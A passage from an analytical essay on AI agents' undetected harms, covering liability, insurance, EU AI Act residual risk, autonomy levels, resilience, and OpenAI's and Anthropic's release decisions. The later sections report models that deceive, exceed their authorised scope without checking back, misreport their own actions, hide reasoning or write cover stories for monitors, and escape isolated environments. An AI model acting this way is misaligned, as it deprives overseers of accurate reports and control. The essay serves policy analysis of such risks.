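Who suffers the loss also matters. The engineering firm already wants to avoid losing orders and lacks only the information, so liability would add nothing. The property manager whose agent harms a builder lacks both the information and the incentive. Shavell's analysis supports regulation in that case, since a regulator can inspect how the agent is set up without waiting for a victim to complain. But the regulator has no record of the harm either, and probably knows less about the agent than the deployer or developer does. Simple rules, such as requiring that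 people can see what an agent has told others about their work, are therefore easier to justify than exact standards.

Insurance has a similar gap, because an insurer pays only when someone claims for a known loss. Suppose an insurer covers the agent in the table, and someone discovers the one first-tier harm that gets past the limits. Claims would come to $5,000 for that harm and $20,000 for the unrecovered half of the eight second-tier harms that audits find. The two undiscovered second-tier harms and both third-tier harms would produce no claims. A premium based on past claims would therefore reflect about $25,000 of the remaining $435,000 loss, or under 6%, so a low premium would be poor evidence that the agent is safe.

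An insurer can still help by refusing cover unless the deployer keeps independent backups or limits what the agent may spend. This would mostly reduce harms that can be prevented or detected, because the insurer has no claims to learn from about which precautions reduce harms that can be neither.

### Residual risk under the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a *high-risk* system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider must remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those it cannot remove, and give deployers the information they need. The *residual risk* must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Act sets no numerical threshold, so the provider has to decide what is acceptable and justify that decision.

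This rule resembles the argument for restraint in form, since a provider that can't judge the remaining risk acceptable can't lawfully sell the system, but it is narrower. The Act applies it only to listed uses, such as selecting job applicants, and to certain regulated products. Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so an order lost by an engineering firm would not count. It also covers only risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce or eliminate.

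That last restriction excludes a third-tier harm from the article only if no redesign would reduce it. If a recruitment agent rejects good candidates with unusual careers without anyone noticing, its provider could reduce the risk by redesigning the agent to pass applications from people with unusual careers to a human reviewer. The provider also has to take account of what it learns once the system is in use. But monitoring would not reveal that a rejected candidate would have done the job well, and the provider could mistake the absence of reported errors for evidence of low risk.

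Nobody has to comply with Article 9 yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including Article 9. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to publish standards on how to comply. Those standards could be more specific about what a provider must show before calling a residual risk acceptable.

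### Limiting autonomy or building resilience

Some researchers would set the limit by how autonomous the agent is. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) describe five levels of autonomy. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths, at the third it picks tools, and at the fourth it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, and they define a fully autonomous agent as one that can do this beyond predefined constraints.

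"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" uses product descriptions and research to examine 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy, and concludes that risks to people grow as users give up control. For some values, such as efficiency, more autonomy brings benefits as well as risks. The paper favours semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, and reports "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents". It also describes a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by checking one warning system against another.

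The review shows how autonomy could increase harm, but it doesn't measure how often harm occurs at each level. Autonomy is also a poor guide to which agents can cause third-tier harms, those that can be neither prevented nor detected. The calendar agent writes no code and chooses only whether to accept or decline, yet it can lose an order without anyone finding out. A coding agent in a sealed test environment can write any code, and a gate can still stop its work from reaching the live system. The case for human control is stronger where a person has information that the agent lacks, as in the missile alarm. A person who saw the same full calendar and lacked the same facts as the calendar agent would add little.

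In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation called STABL and argue for a broad set of defences, of which making models behave well is only one. They consider resilience the most neglected of these defences. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

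That example depends on harms that people can count. A crash leaves a damaged car and usually a police report, so researchers can compare crash rates for self-driving cars and human drivers. They can't make that comparison for orders lost without a trace. The example is a good argument against restraint when harms can be prevented or detected, but a weaker one when they can be neither.

Resilience may still be the more useful idea for third-tier harm, because it can reduce the damage from a harm that nobody has noticed. If foundations judge proposals by different methods, for example, a proposal that one wrongly rejects has another chance elsewhere. A firm that has human buyers place a fifth of its orders limits the damage from a recurring error by its agent. Such measures reduce c₃ or n₃ in the formula even if nobody knows either number. But they also cost money, and Kapoor and colleagues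 present a research programme rather than evidence that particular measures work.

Meanwhile, AI is being deployed faster than such measures are being put in place, including in some settings where failures would do great harm. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that it is being adopted faster than the ability to guard against the risks is growing.

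### Release decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers face the same decision before deployers do. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, carried by CNA, 2026) cites The Wall Street Journal as reporting that the company had planned an October launch and that the model was expected in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

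The journalist Alyssa Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons for shelving the model. It showed what the company considered high levels of deception, and it would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions.

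An agent that exceeds its scope is more likely to find gaps in its limits. One that misreports its actions makes harm harder to detect, at least for an owner who relies on its reports. OpenAI could compare measurable behaviour with a standard, so it did not need to know how much undetected harm the model would cause. This comparison is a practical substitute for an upper bound on that harm, although a model can pass both tests and still cause the engineering firm to lose its order.

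Some staff at the leading companies doubt that such tests will be enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who say many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. The sources are anonymous, and the report doesn't give the share of employees who hold each view.

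One concern is that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. If so, audits that read a model's reasoning will miss more, and harms that only such audits could find will move from the second tier (detectable but not preventable) to the third (neither). Harms that leave independent evidence, such as a payment in the bank's records, would stay in their current tier.

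OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. It had already described some changes on November 18. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. OpenAI also said the Hugging Face incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

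Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face incident, which supports the first point. An internal model can affect fewer people and tasks, and staff can watch it more closely than customers would. But a company that uses the model to write its code or run its research has still deployed an agent, and has to ask which of that agent's mistakes nobody would find.
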